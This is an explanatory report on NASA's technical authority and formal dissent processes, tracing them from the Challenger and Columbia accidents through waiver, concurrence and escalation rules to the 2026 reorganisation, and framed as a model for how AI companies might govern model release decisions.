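# NASA's technical authority and formal dissent as models for AI release decisions

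## Why did NASA create a separate engineering authority?

NASA's technical authority is a line of engineering, safety and medical officials who own the agency's technical requirements and report separately from its programme managers. The managers hold programmatic authority, which means they answer for cost, schedule and results. NASA separated the two lines on the recommendation of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. NASA also set up a process for formal dissent, a documented disagreement that it must review at successively higher levels until it is settled.

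Any organisation with a dangerous product must decide who should be able to stop a risky launch or release, and what should happen to an objection that is overruled. NASA's technical authority and formal dissent process are one answer. The Administrator, who heads the agency, can overrule every objection, so no objector has an absolute veto.

An AI company faces the same question when it releases a model outside the company, whether as an app, as a paid service for other firms' software, or as files anyone can download. Someone has to decide whether the tests for dangerous abilities were thorough enough and the safeguards strong enough to release the model, or whether to hold it back while competitors go ahead. The company can withdraw an app later but cannot recall files that people have already copied.

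### The Challenger teleconference

NASA's system grew out of two accidents, seventeen years apart. In the first, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before, in a teleconference with NASA managers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the main participants.

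The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings NASA had flown, in January 1985, were at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas blew past the first of the two rings in a joint and left a long arc of blackened grease. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the recovered hardware, thought cold rubber would move into place too slowly to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F.

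The evidence was thin. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight launched at 75°F had also shown soot behind a seal, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled at the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing, on the eve of a launch, a new launch rule that might ground the shuttle until April.

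Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, tried once more with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they could not get anyone to listen. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. When Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

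Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said the break was Thiokol's own idea. The Commission's view was closer to McDonald's. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

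Over those few hours the burden of proof had moved from showing that the launch was safe to showing that it was unsafe. In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its booster was fit to fly. That night, Lund testified to the Commission, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it. When data are inconclusive, whoever carries the burden loses, so the switch was enough to decide the outcome without any new evidence about the seals. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the task had been hopeless. Five of the seals held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could show that the flight was outside NASA's experience, but not that disaster was certain.

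The objection also stopped too low in the hierarchy. Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided not to take it to the next level of shuttle management. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, which he regarded as resolved at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he would not have launched if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but the Commission also thought that fully airing the objections would probably have stopped the flight.

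The top officials also did not know about the waivers, which are documented permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement. After seal damage on a 1985 flight, Mulloy, the project manager, placed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for his own project six times in a row before Challenger.

### How anomalies became normal

Marshall's managers were not the only people who had grown used to damaged seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision and later worked on the Columbia investigation, uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people gradually accept anomalies because earlier ones did no visible harm. Her chapter in Vaughan, Brown and La Porte's *NASA Cultures* (2006) describes the steps. The shuttle's design did not allow for any O-ring erosion. When erosion first appeared, engineers inspected the damage, calculated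 that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for the next one. When a clean flight followed a bad one, the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. An unusually bad result seemed to be a fluke, and once erosion had become frequent, its regularity suggested to them that the shuttle was working as predicted.

In Vaughan's account, this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Managers and engineers followed procedure at each step, which made them feel sure that they had done everything possible for safety. Giving engineers more power may not be enough to solve the problem, because they took part in the normalizing too.

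The shuttle's foam insulation had a similar history. Starting with the first flight in 1981, pieces fell from the external fuel tank and damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and NASA treated the damage as a maintenance job. Vaughan found no trail of memos about foam like the one worried engineers had left about the O-rings.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, the winged crew vehicle, and hit a booster. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this was the first such loss that the programme declined to class as an in-flight anomaly, and it was logged as a lesser "action" instead. Managers then accepted the case for flying at the next flight readiness review, where NASA organisations state whether a mission is ready to launch. Linda Ham, a shuttle manager who had attended that review, reread the argument three months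 later, when Columbia was already in orbit with a hole in its wing, and wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

### Three requests for a picture

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* traced the shuttle's loss to a piece of foam that struck and breached the front edge of the left wing 81.7 seconds into the flight. On re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

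Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had caught the impact clearly. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which earlier tests had validated for debris of up to three cubic inches. This piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. They knew how uncertain their estimate was, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

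Three requests went up, by three routes, as the Board reconstructed them:

- Bob Page, who chaired the group analysing launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. In a teaching case on the accident, NASA (2013) notes that Hale held a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure, which the agency had rarely used.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, on behalf of employees working on the debris analysis.
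- Rodney Rocha, the NASA co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike, e-mailed his own engineering management on 21 January. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On the morning of 22 January, NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them claimed one, so she ended the effort without asking the Debris Assessment Team. Ham later said she had never learned of the engineers' requests, and The New York Times (2003) reported her saying that she spent much of that day trying to find out who wanted the images. Her account may well be true, because she was asking managers about an official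 requirement, and the engineers who needed the images had sent their request up a different line.

Rocha had sent his request through the engineering directorate because managers from the mission's chain of command had taken little part in his team's work. Programme managers therefore saw it as a technical wish rather than an operational need. A contractor manager then told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. To establish the need, they had to show that the damage was dangerous, but they couldn't show that without the pictures. NASA "inverted this burden of proof", the Board wrote. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar burden in 1986.

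Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited the safety posters around the building that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it because, he told the Board, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a mission operations official offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels. He declined, thinking that programme managers would refuse again without definitive data.

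On 24 January the team's contractors stressed the uncertainties in their analysis but concluded that it did not show a threat to the flight. Engineers at the briefing believed that managers took in the conclusion but not the uncertainties. Spaceflight Now reported that the Mission Management Team's meeting that day focused on the tiles and nearly dismissed the possibility of damage to the carbon panels on the wing's edge, where the foam had hit. Rocha later told ABC television that he regretted not speaking up at that meeting.

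Managers had reasons to prefer a finding that the foam was not dangerous. NASA headquarters was holding the shuttle programme to a launch on 19 February 2004 that would complete the core of the space station, and had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. A finding that foam was dangerous would have delayed the next flight, and Ham was also due to be launch integration manager for that flight. According to notes from the time, she said that nothing could be done about damage even if pictures revealed it. The Board found that managers had convinced themselves of this without studying it.

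### Safety staff on the programme's money

The obvious place for Rocha to turn was NASA's safety organisation, which the agency had rebuilt after Challenger. The Presidential Commission had called for a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that it did not do what the commission intended, because its head had no direct authority and safety work still depended on the programmes and field centres for money. Government auditors had raised the funding problem in 1990.

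By 2003 the shuttle programme was buying safety services from the safety organisations at the centres, so its budget determined how much safety work it got, and it was paying the people who were supposed to check it. Careers in safety had lost prestige. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the means to run detailed analyses. They could either approve the programme's work or argue against it in committee with people who almost always had more information.

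The safety representatives on the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team were largely silent. When a headquarters colleague asked Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, about getting pictures of the shuttle, he deferred to shuttle management. O'Connor worked outside the programme, so dependence on its funding can hardly be the whole explanation. He also had no line authority over the programme's safety staff, and someone else was responsible for the engineering judgement.

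### What the Board took from the Navy

The Board looked mainly to two US Navy programmes for a better arrangement. Naval Reactors runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which certifies that submarines can keep the sea out and recover from flooding, began two months after the Navy lost the USS Thresher in 1963. In both programmes, the people who control the technical requirements are separate from the managers who watch cost and schedule. A submarine programme manager cannot change a safety requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that verifies compliance. Naval Reactors also encourages minority opinions, and its leaders hold that when nobody offers one, management must do the critical examination itself.

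At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the requirements are also responsible for safety, whereas NASA had tried giving that responsibility to a separate oversight office. The Board concluded that technical and safety engineers should set requirements, grant waivers, and have a voice equal to and independent of the programme manager's.

It is hard to say how much the Navy's record owes to this structure. Naval Reactors also had constant, rigorous training and a director who served at least eight years, and the Board acknowledged that the organisations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. The case for separation rests at least as much on what went wrong at NASA without it.

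### Recommendation R7.5-1

The Board's central organisational recommendation (R7.5-1) was that NASA establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority. This body would be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, and would take a disciplined approach to hazards throughout the shuttle's life. The Board listed eight minimum duties for it, and the table pairs each with a fact from the two investigations that helps to explain it. The pairings are this report's interpretation, not the Board's.

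| Duty of the new authority | Relevant history |
|---|---|
| Set and maintain technical standards across the shuttle programme | The programme controlled the requirements as well as the schedule |
| Alone grant waivers to those standards | Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint six times in a row |
| Analyse trends and risks at every level, from subsystem upwards | The problem database omitted foam strikes that managers had not declared anomalies |
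| Own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards | Many hazard reports relied on judgements such as "based on experience from previous flights" |
| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | From 2001 the programme required Boeing to analyse hazards only subsystem by subsystem |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The programme logged the October 2002 foam loss as an "action" |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The Johnson division chief assessed his own activities |
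| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | The Board wanted recertification before any flights beyond 2010 |

Control of waivers probably mattered most. The Board counted 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review. A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to grant another. Under R7.5-1, the manager would have to ask someone with no stake in the date and make the case for flying, which would restore the burden of proof that applied before the Thiokol call. The power to classify anomalies would counter normalization at an earlier stage, because the programme could no longer relabel a warning as routine.

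Under the last clause, NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no connection to the programme's schedule or costs. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, gave the headquarters safety office direct line authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with independent resources.

R7.5-1 has no provision for an Administrator who wants to launch after the authority has refused to verify readiness. The Board had considered a stronger arrangement, proposed by a 2002 task force, in which an independent safety function would hold one of three "keys" to every launch and could stop any flight by withholding it. The Board called this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have the power to shut down flight preparations. That power would bind programme managers, but not necessarily the head of the agency.

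Under the Board's recommendation R9.1-1, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the next shuttle launch, but the authority itself did not have to be working by that launch. NASA then had to report to Congress each year on its progress.

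## How does technical authority work at NASA?

NASA first responded to the Board with a system of warrants. It would give named engineers, called warrant holders, authority over technical matters, and both their authority and their funding would be independent of the programmes they checked. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) trace the idea to the Board's advice to build something like the Navy's reactor and submarine programmes.

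NASA's *NPR 7120.5D* (2007), a new edition of the agency's rulebook for space flight projects, took effect on 6 March 2007. NASA now delegated technical authority through its existing engineering, safety and medical organisations instead of through warrant holders.

Hyde and colleagues explain the change largely by the example of their own centre, Goddard. It lent engineers to projects but kept them under engineering managers, so it already had a second reporting line. The centres that worked on the shuttle were instead organised around programmes, which often stretched across several centres, and people questioned whether a concern could get past a programme that did not accept it. NASA moved the whole agency towards Goddard's pattern. According to NASA (2013), the agency also made the change to bring its rulebook into line with its 2005 governance overhaul and to make accountability clearer.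 NASA extended technical authority to all its programmes, although the Board's recommendation concerned only the shuttle.

The change brought the authorities closer to the work but made them somewhat less independent of it. An engineer who works on a project every day is much harder to out-argue than the shuttle's safety staff were in 2003. But a project's engineering authority now also leads its design and development work, so the person who judges a design has often helped to produce it. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, guidance from the early years of the new system, cites the principle that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work". It barred engineers with both technical and programmatic duties from presiding over waivers of their project's requirements unless a second engineering authority, who had no programmatic duties, agreed.

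According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the 2007 system implements the Board's recommendation R7.5-1. It does so loosely, because the Board wanted an authority with no connection to cost or schedule, but under the present rules, the authorities are to help projects balance "technical merit, cost, schedule, and safety".

### From the Administrator to a project's lead engineer

The detailed rules are in NASA's *NID 7120.148*, a December 2024 reissue of NPR 7120.5F, a later edition of the rulebook. The principles behind them are in a governance handbook, NPD 1000.0C, which NASA (2020) revised in December 2023. Both documents are past their printed expiry dates, but this may not matter much, because NASA evidently extends such dates. The handbook's cover gives January 2025, while a list of directives reproduced in NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying To Erase NASA's DEIA Directives* (2025)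 gives June 2025.

There are three technical authorities. Engineering owns the design standards and specifications. Safety and mission assurance covers safety, reliability and quality. Health and medical sets the requirements that protect people's health and performance. At Goddard, Hyde and colleagues trace the engineering chain through eight links:

1. NASA Administrator
2. Associate Administrator, the agency's top civil servant
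3. Chief Engineer
4. Director of Goddard
5. Director of Goddard's engineering directorate
6. Division chief
7. Branch head
8. Lead systems engineer on the project

Safety authority also passes from the Administrator through the Associate Administrator, in this case to the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance. The Administrator delegates medical authority directly to the Chief Health and Medical Officer. Every delegation must be formal and traceable to the Administrator, so the authorities get their power from the one official who can overrule all of them.

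Most NASA engineers, including those who run the calculations and draw the parts, do not hold delegated technical authority. They must take a concern to the project manager, their own engineering managers or the project's chief engineer, who can use the authority on their behalf.

### Who pays them and who appraises them

NASA requires that the people who receive these delegations be funded independently of the programmatic line. Those who work at a centre stay in its engineering, safety or medical organisation, and managers there sign their performance appraisals. A project manager therefore cannot punish an engineer who objects by giving them a bad appraisal or cutting off their salary. This addresses the funding problem that the Board found in the shuttle programme.

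The programme or project manager still has some influence over who becomes chief engineer. The centre director appoints the chief engineers of programmes and of the most important projects, and NASA's Chief Engineer approves the choice, but the manager must also agree. This rule may help the manager and chief engineer work well together day to day. It also lets the manager object to a candidate with a reputation for saying no.

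Centres depend on missions for much of their work, which could limit a technical authority's independence even when no programme pays their salary. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026), Isaacman promised centres enough money to maintain critical capabilities regardless of their current missions. He also ordered new funding lines to "better align Centers to the Mission Directorates they support", which are the headquarters divisions that run the programmes. The first change should make technical staff more secure, but the second might tie them more closely to the programmes.

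### Setting a requirement and refusing to waive it

Technical authorities (TAs) sit on the boards that control a project's design, give an independent view of its risks, and oversee the formal dissent process. Their opinions are supposed to represent more than one person's judgement. Hyde and colleagues tell lead engineers to bring the project a response from the engineering community, which is "not necessarily the TA's personal perspective". TAs have the firmest power over the requirements they own, because a project needs their approval to depart from one.

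An example from NASA's *Waiver Process*, a presentation on the 2007 rules, shows how far this power goes. A project is choosing a pressure tank. The presentation uses letters instead of numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agency standard requires a safety factor of 1.5, meaning the tank must withstand one and a half times its expected load. The project has chosen a tank wrapped in composite fibre and, to be cautious, has raised the factor to 1.7.

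The project then decides to use a plain metal tank and to drop its extra margin, which brings the factor back to 1.5. It can approve both changes itself, because it set both requirements. The engineering authority can argue against the changes on the control board. If it loses there and still thinks the tank is dangerous, its only option is to escalate.

Next, to save weight, the project asks for a factor of 1.4. This is below the agency's minimum, so it needs a waiver from the technical authority. The request must include the reasons, a risk evaluation and supporting material. The project must also tell the next level of management because, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, someone higher up may have relied on the requirement in a separate risk analysis without the project's knowledge. The organisation that set the requirement decides unless it has delegated that power, and any other organisation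 with a substantial interest must agree. For a tank that might burst, that would probably include the safety organisation.

If the authority refuses, the project has no waiver, and its manager cannot grant one. At this level the authority can block.

The manager can then dispute the refusal. Officials from the two lines try to settle the dispute at successively higher levels, and the final appeal goes to the Administrator. If the Administrator sides with the project, NASA can fly the tank at 1.4 even if every engineer in the chain objects.

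NASA headquarters decides some waiver requests instead of leaving them to the engineer on the project. Under *NPR 8715.3E*, the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance delegates most decisions on mission assurance requirements but keeps those on orbital debris, planetary protection and nuclear flight safety. These hazards extend well beyond a single mission, and project teams have little reason of their own to worry about them.

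How much the authority can block also depends on who wrote the requirement. Lawrence Mulloy had imposed the O-ring constraint on his own project, and he waived it six times before Challenger. Under today's rules he might still have been able to waive it, since a project can relax some of the requirements it sets for itself. NASA also treats waivers as normal. The rulebook calls adjusting requirements "an expected and accepted part" of setting them properly, and the governance handbook says projects should keep only the minimum needed for safety and success, as part of a drive to increase "decision velocity". The authorities have to agree to these reductions, so they can slow the process, but they can also become used to approving them.

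### Whose agreement NASA needs when lives are at risk

The rules on concurrence cover what the waiver rules may miss, because they apply to a decision to accept risk even when nobody has broken a requirement. When a risk to human safety remains after a project has done what it can, the rulebook requires four things:

- The responsible technical authorities formally concur, on the technical merits of the case.
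- The safety organisation agrees that the risk is acceptable.
- The people who will bear the risk formally consent to it, either themselves or through an official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors.
- The responsible programme, project or operations manager formally accepts the risk.

The governance handbook is slightly stricter than the rulebook on the first of these. It says that the authorities' concurrence includes agreement that the risk is acceptable, so an engineer who finds the calculations correct must also judge the risk acceptable before concurring.

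The four agreements serve different purposes. An astronaut's willingness to fly does not override an engineer's refusal to concur, and the engineer cannot consent on the astronaut's behalf. Risk acceptance, a named official's decision to proceed with a known remaining risk, stays with the manager, who is still "ultimately responsible" for the project's safety. NASA did not follow the Naval Reactors model, in which the engineers who own the requirements are also responsible for safety. The consent rule depends on NASA being able to identify the people at risk and ask them, which is easier with a crew than with everyone under a flight path.

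If these rules had existed in January 2003, they might have helped Rodney Rocha. He sent his request for pictures of Columbia up the engineering line, and programme managers treated it as optional because that line had no formal say. Under the present rules, managers would have needed the engineering authority to concur before they accepted the risk from the foam strike, and the authority could have refused to concur without pictures. But the managers would first have had to recognise that they were accepting a risk, and they believed that the foam posed no danger to the flight.

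The two sides should settle a dispute "whenever possible" before the project acts, but a manager may "proceed at risk" while the dispute is still open if they think that is in the project's best interest. The manager must make sure the next level up in both lines knows. In the tank example, the factory could start making the thinner tank during the dispute, and NASA might later have to scrap it.

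That is reasonable for a tank, which NASA can build again, but not for a launch, because an appeal that succeeds after lift-off comes too late. The rule on proceeding at risk does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible steps, or specify how it fits with the requirement for concurrence. The sensible reading is that a manager may continue work that can be redone but needs the authorities' concurrence before exposing anyone to the disputed risk. An organisation that copied NASA's rules would do well to state this explicitly.

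When a technical authority refuses a waiver, the project manager can no longer make the decision. If the manager persists, the decision goes to someone more senior, along with the objection. Before the Challenger launch, the O-ring objection never reached the shuttle programme manager or the launch director. A refusal may feel much like a veto to the project manager, but "engineering veto" is the wrong name for technical authority because the NASA Administrator can overrule any refusal.

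### Independent analysis

A technical authority's right to refuse is of limited use if it cannot check a project's calculations. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which the agency set up after the Columbia accident, makes its own technical assessments. NASA's rules place the Center under the Chief Engineer, who must ensure that programmes give it the data it requests and respond to its findings.

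The centre has no power to approve or forbid anything, and a programme can disagree with its assessments. But it gives worried engineers a third party with its own specialists, which they lacked before both shuttle accidents. Given time, such a party might have narrowed the uncertainty about the cold O-rings or the damaged wing, though there were only a few hours to do so on the night before the Challenger launch.

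The centre answers to the Chief Engineer, so it is independent of a project's managers but not of the engineering hierarchy. Its position therefore changed when NASA changed the Chief Engineer's job in 2026.

### The July 2025 letter and the reorganisation

In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent a letter of dissent to Sean Duffy, the interim Administrator. *NASA Personnel Warn of 'Dire' Consequences of Proposed Cuts* (Daleo, 2025) reported that they objected to "rapid and wasteful changes" that the White House had dictated, including deep budget cuts and possible staff reductions. They also warned of weaker safety protocols and a "culture of fear" that kept employees quiet.

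If its specialists leave, a technical authority may keep the right to refuse a waiver but lose the ability to tell when it should. If working engineers are afraid to speak, their concerns never reach the people who can refuse a waiver. The letter was also a dissent about policy, addressed directly to the head of the agency. The waiver and concurrence rules don't give anyone a say over NASA's budget.

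The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress established after the Apollo 1 fire, had similar concerns. According to NASA, the panel's report on 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* gives the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders. The panel worried that leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets were weakening oversight as NASA relied more on commercial partners.

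On 22 May 2026, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman reorganised the top of both the programme and technical authority lines. Until then, the mission directorates had reported to the Associate Administrator, who also delegated engineering and safety authority to the two chiefs. The directorates now report directly to the Administrator, and the Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, is also Chief Engineer (NASA, 2026). Isaacman argued that taking the programmes out of Kshatriya's line would let Kshatriya advise with "maximum objectivity", and cited the Columbia Board's conclusions. Scott Pace, a space policy scholar and former NASA official, told SpacePolicyOnline that the changes looked reasonable and reflected many past lessons (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026).

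Isaacman's argument has some force, since the programmatic and engineering lines no longer meet below the Administrator. But the change has drawbacks for anyone making an appeal. The Chief Engineer and the Associate Administrator used to be two people, so the Associate Administrator could give an engineering dispute a fresh hearing. The next step up is now the Administrator, who has become the direct superior of the officials running the programmes. The safety chief receives authority through the head of engineering, which makes the safety and engineering lines less separate than they were. Under the December 2024 rulebook, the Associate Administrator also decides whether programmes and the most important projects may move to their next phase, so Kshatriya still has a large programmatic job if NASA has kept that rule.

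The same letter gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend, with advice from the safety panel, how to "better align, integrate, and empower" the technical authorities while preserving their independence. The review was also to consider adding a fourth authority, for operations, to represent the teams who fly the missions. Such an authority might have been able to press for pictures of Columbia even after Rocha declined a mission operations official's offer to seek them.

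Kshatriya's duties have kept growing. In a November 2026 message to employees, published by Cowing (2026) in *Amit Kshatriya*, he said he was launching NASA Builds, an effort to strengthen the agency as "one integrated production enterprise". Engineers who build hardware themselves may well become better at judging other people's, which would help technical authority. But Kshatriya leads this effort and also hears appeals on engineering decisions, and the Board wanted that authority kept away from production pressures. Some of the work may fall to Christina Koch, an astronaut who flew around the Moon on Artemis II in 2026 and whom NASA (2026) named acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November.

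## How is a formal dissent raised, escalated and recorded?

Anyone on a NASA project team can raise a formal dissent, including the many engineers who hold no technical authority and cannot refuse a waiver. NASA (2024) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interest and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissenter is entitled to a documented decision from someone more senior and can appeal as far as the Administrator, but has no right to stop the work in the meantime.

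### What counts as a formal dissent

The handbook that accompanies the rules, NASA (2022), sets three conditions for a formal dissent. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale rather than "unyielding opposition". The dissenter must judge the issue important enough for higher management to decide. They must also specifically ask NASA to record the dissent and resolve it through the formal process, so even a forceful objection in a meeting is not a formal dissent without that request.

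Team members who have doubts about a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or dissent. NASA wants them to dissent only on serious matters. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), an early set of training slides, called a dissent "a big deal" and ruled out objections such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." But the dissenter decides whether an issue is serious enough, so a manager cannot dismiss a dissent as too trivial to hear. A dissent need not be about safety. One of the handbook's examples is a manager who thinks the deadline for a design review is unreasonable.

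The high threshold is a weakness when a problem grows gradually. As O-ring damage came to seem normal before Challenger, an engineer who could accept each small increase might never have thought any of them worth a formal dissent.

Hyde and colleagues add that a formal dissent must be against a decision that has already been made, although NASA expects people to voice their concerns while the team is still deliberating. People of any seniority can use the process, but NASA's rules bind contractors only as far as their contracts specify. Roger Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, so even today his right to use the process would depend on Thiokol's contract with NASA.

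A formal dissent also differs from whistleblowing. A whistleblower typically reports wrongdoing to an outside investigator, whereas a dissenter can think that everyone acted properly and still made a mistake. NASA's Ames Research Center keeps its dissent process separate from employee grievances and complaints to the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Staff can instead report a concern anonymously through the NASA Safety Reporting System. Dissenters can hardly stay anonymous, because they have to work through the dispute with the people they disagree with.

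None of these routes stops work immediately. The Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance can do that by suspending any activity that poses an unacceptable risk to people, property, the environment or the mission. The chief does not have to wait for a dissent, and the dissent process does not limit this power. The Administrator is the chief's superior and could presumably lift the suspension, so the power is not a veto.

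### A dissent over a pressure tank

Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner each presented a formal dissent of their own at their 2023 seminar. One concerned a safe mode on the X-ray telescope XRISM. Another concerned a laser for ATLAS, an instrument that measures the height of ice from orbit. The third concerned "Class 1/Div 2", a rating for electrical equipment used where flammable gas may be present. The published slides list these disputes but don't describe them, so this section uses an invented case.

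In this version of the pressure tank example, the project's chief engineer has approved a waiver for a safety factor of 1.4 instead of the agency's standard 1.5. A stress analyst on the project, who has no technical authority, thinks the thinner tank could burst. One of six test tanks cracked at a weld after 60 fillings, and the project plans to fill the flight tank 40 times.

Suppose the analyst works at Ames. Under NASA's *Ames Formal Dissent Process* (2021), they can begin without paperwork by asking either the deputy director of their own directorate or one of the centre's senior technical authorities. They choose the Ames Chief Engineer, who may suggest that ordinary management handle the dissent instead, but cannot send it there unless the analyst agrees.

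If there is time, the analyst and the project's chief engineer now write a joint memo. They start with the facts they agree on, which are the six tests, the one crack and the number of fillings. Then each sets out a position, the reasons for it, its consequences and a recommendation. The project's chief engineer blames the crack on a bad weld, points out that X-rays of the flight tank show a good one, and warns that further tests would take six weeks. The analyst suspects the thinner metal caused it, in which case a good weld would not help, and wants either more tests or a return to 1.5. Both sides approve the memo, and anyone else the decision affects must concur with it.

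NASA has a practical reason for making opponents write together. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, an early guide to the process, other programmes had found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and sometimes settled it before it reached a higher manager. The tank memo might show that the dispute depends on the cause of a single crack, and that nobody has cut the weld open to look. A few days of laboratory tests could then settle it. A joint memo would also have given Columbia's managers a written account of the uncertainties in the foam analysis.

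If the two still disagree, the Ames Chief Engineer reviews the memo and decides. NASA requires a dissent to go to at least two levels of management above the original decision, so the centre's director also learns of it. The analyst can appeal to the director, and NASA's Chief Engineer then learns of the dispute too. After that, the analyst can take it to headquarters and eventually to the Administrator.

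Notifying the second level makes it harder for one manager to suppress an objection. If someone had asked for a formal dissent under the present rule, Stanley Reinartz could not have kept Thiokol's objection to the Challenger launch from the next level of shuttle management. The rule might also have suited Rodney Rocha, who did not want to bypass his chain of command, because a formal dissent goes up through that chain.

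The route can be much longer when several centres share a project. NASA's handbook gives the example of a deputy chief engineer who objects to a technical decision about the Orion crew capsule's launch abort system. The dissent could go to the system's chief engineer, Orion's chief engineer, a board of senior engineers from every centre involved, a council of centre leaders, and NASA's Chief Engineer before it reached the Administrator. Senior engineers at the dissenter's own centre can disagree with the dissent but cannot end it, and their view is sent up with the dissenter's.

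### The record and who can read it

Management must document its decision and give it to the dissenter and the managers it notified. The decision also goes into the project's retrievable records. An official who rejects a dissent must explain why to the person who raised it and to the people above them. If the tank later bursts, investigators should be able to find out who knew about the crack, what each side recommended and why NASA went ahead. A manager who knows that this record will exist has a reason to think harder before overruling the analyst.

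When a project asks for a waiver of one of the rulebook's own requirements, NASA also wants the request to describe any dissent and name the dissenter. Whoever approves the waiver then sees the objection alongside the case for granting it.

The public usually sees none of this, because the rules require NASA to give the decision to the people involved and put it in project files, but not to publish it. Each centre must keep a list of its dissents, showing the status of each and how high it was escalated, and Ames gives its director an annual count for each directorate. These lists could show how often dissenters appeal and, if NASA added the outcomes, how often they win. Without access to them, outsiders have to judge the process by the few disputes that become public.

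*Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public success stories among US agencies' dissent channels. The channels may have succeeded more often than the public record shows, because an agency that quietly fixes a problem has little to announce. Some channels only make leaders aware of a disagreement, while others, including NASA's, are meant to resolve it.

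### How long it takes

NASA's agency-wide rules call for a "timely" review but set no deadlines. Ames allows fewer than 10 working days for each of four stages: deciding who should hear a dissent, the first review, an appeal to a centre-wide board, and a review by the centre's director. A dissent that goes through all four could therefore take nearly eight weeks before it leaves Ames. The tank's analyst could skip the board by going through the Ames Chief Engineer, which would save about two weeks.

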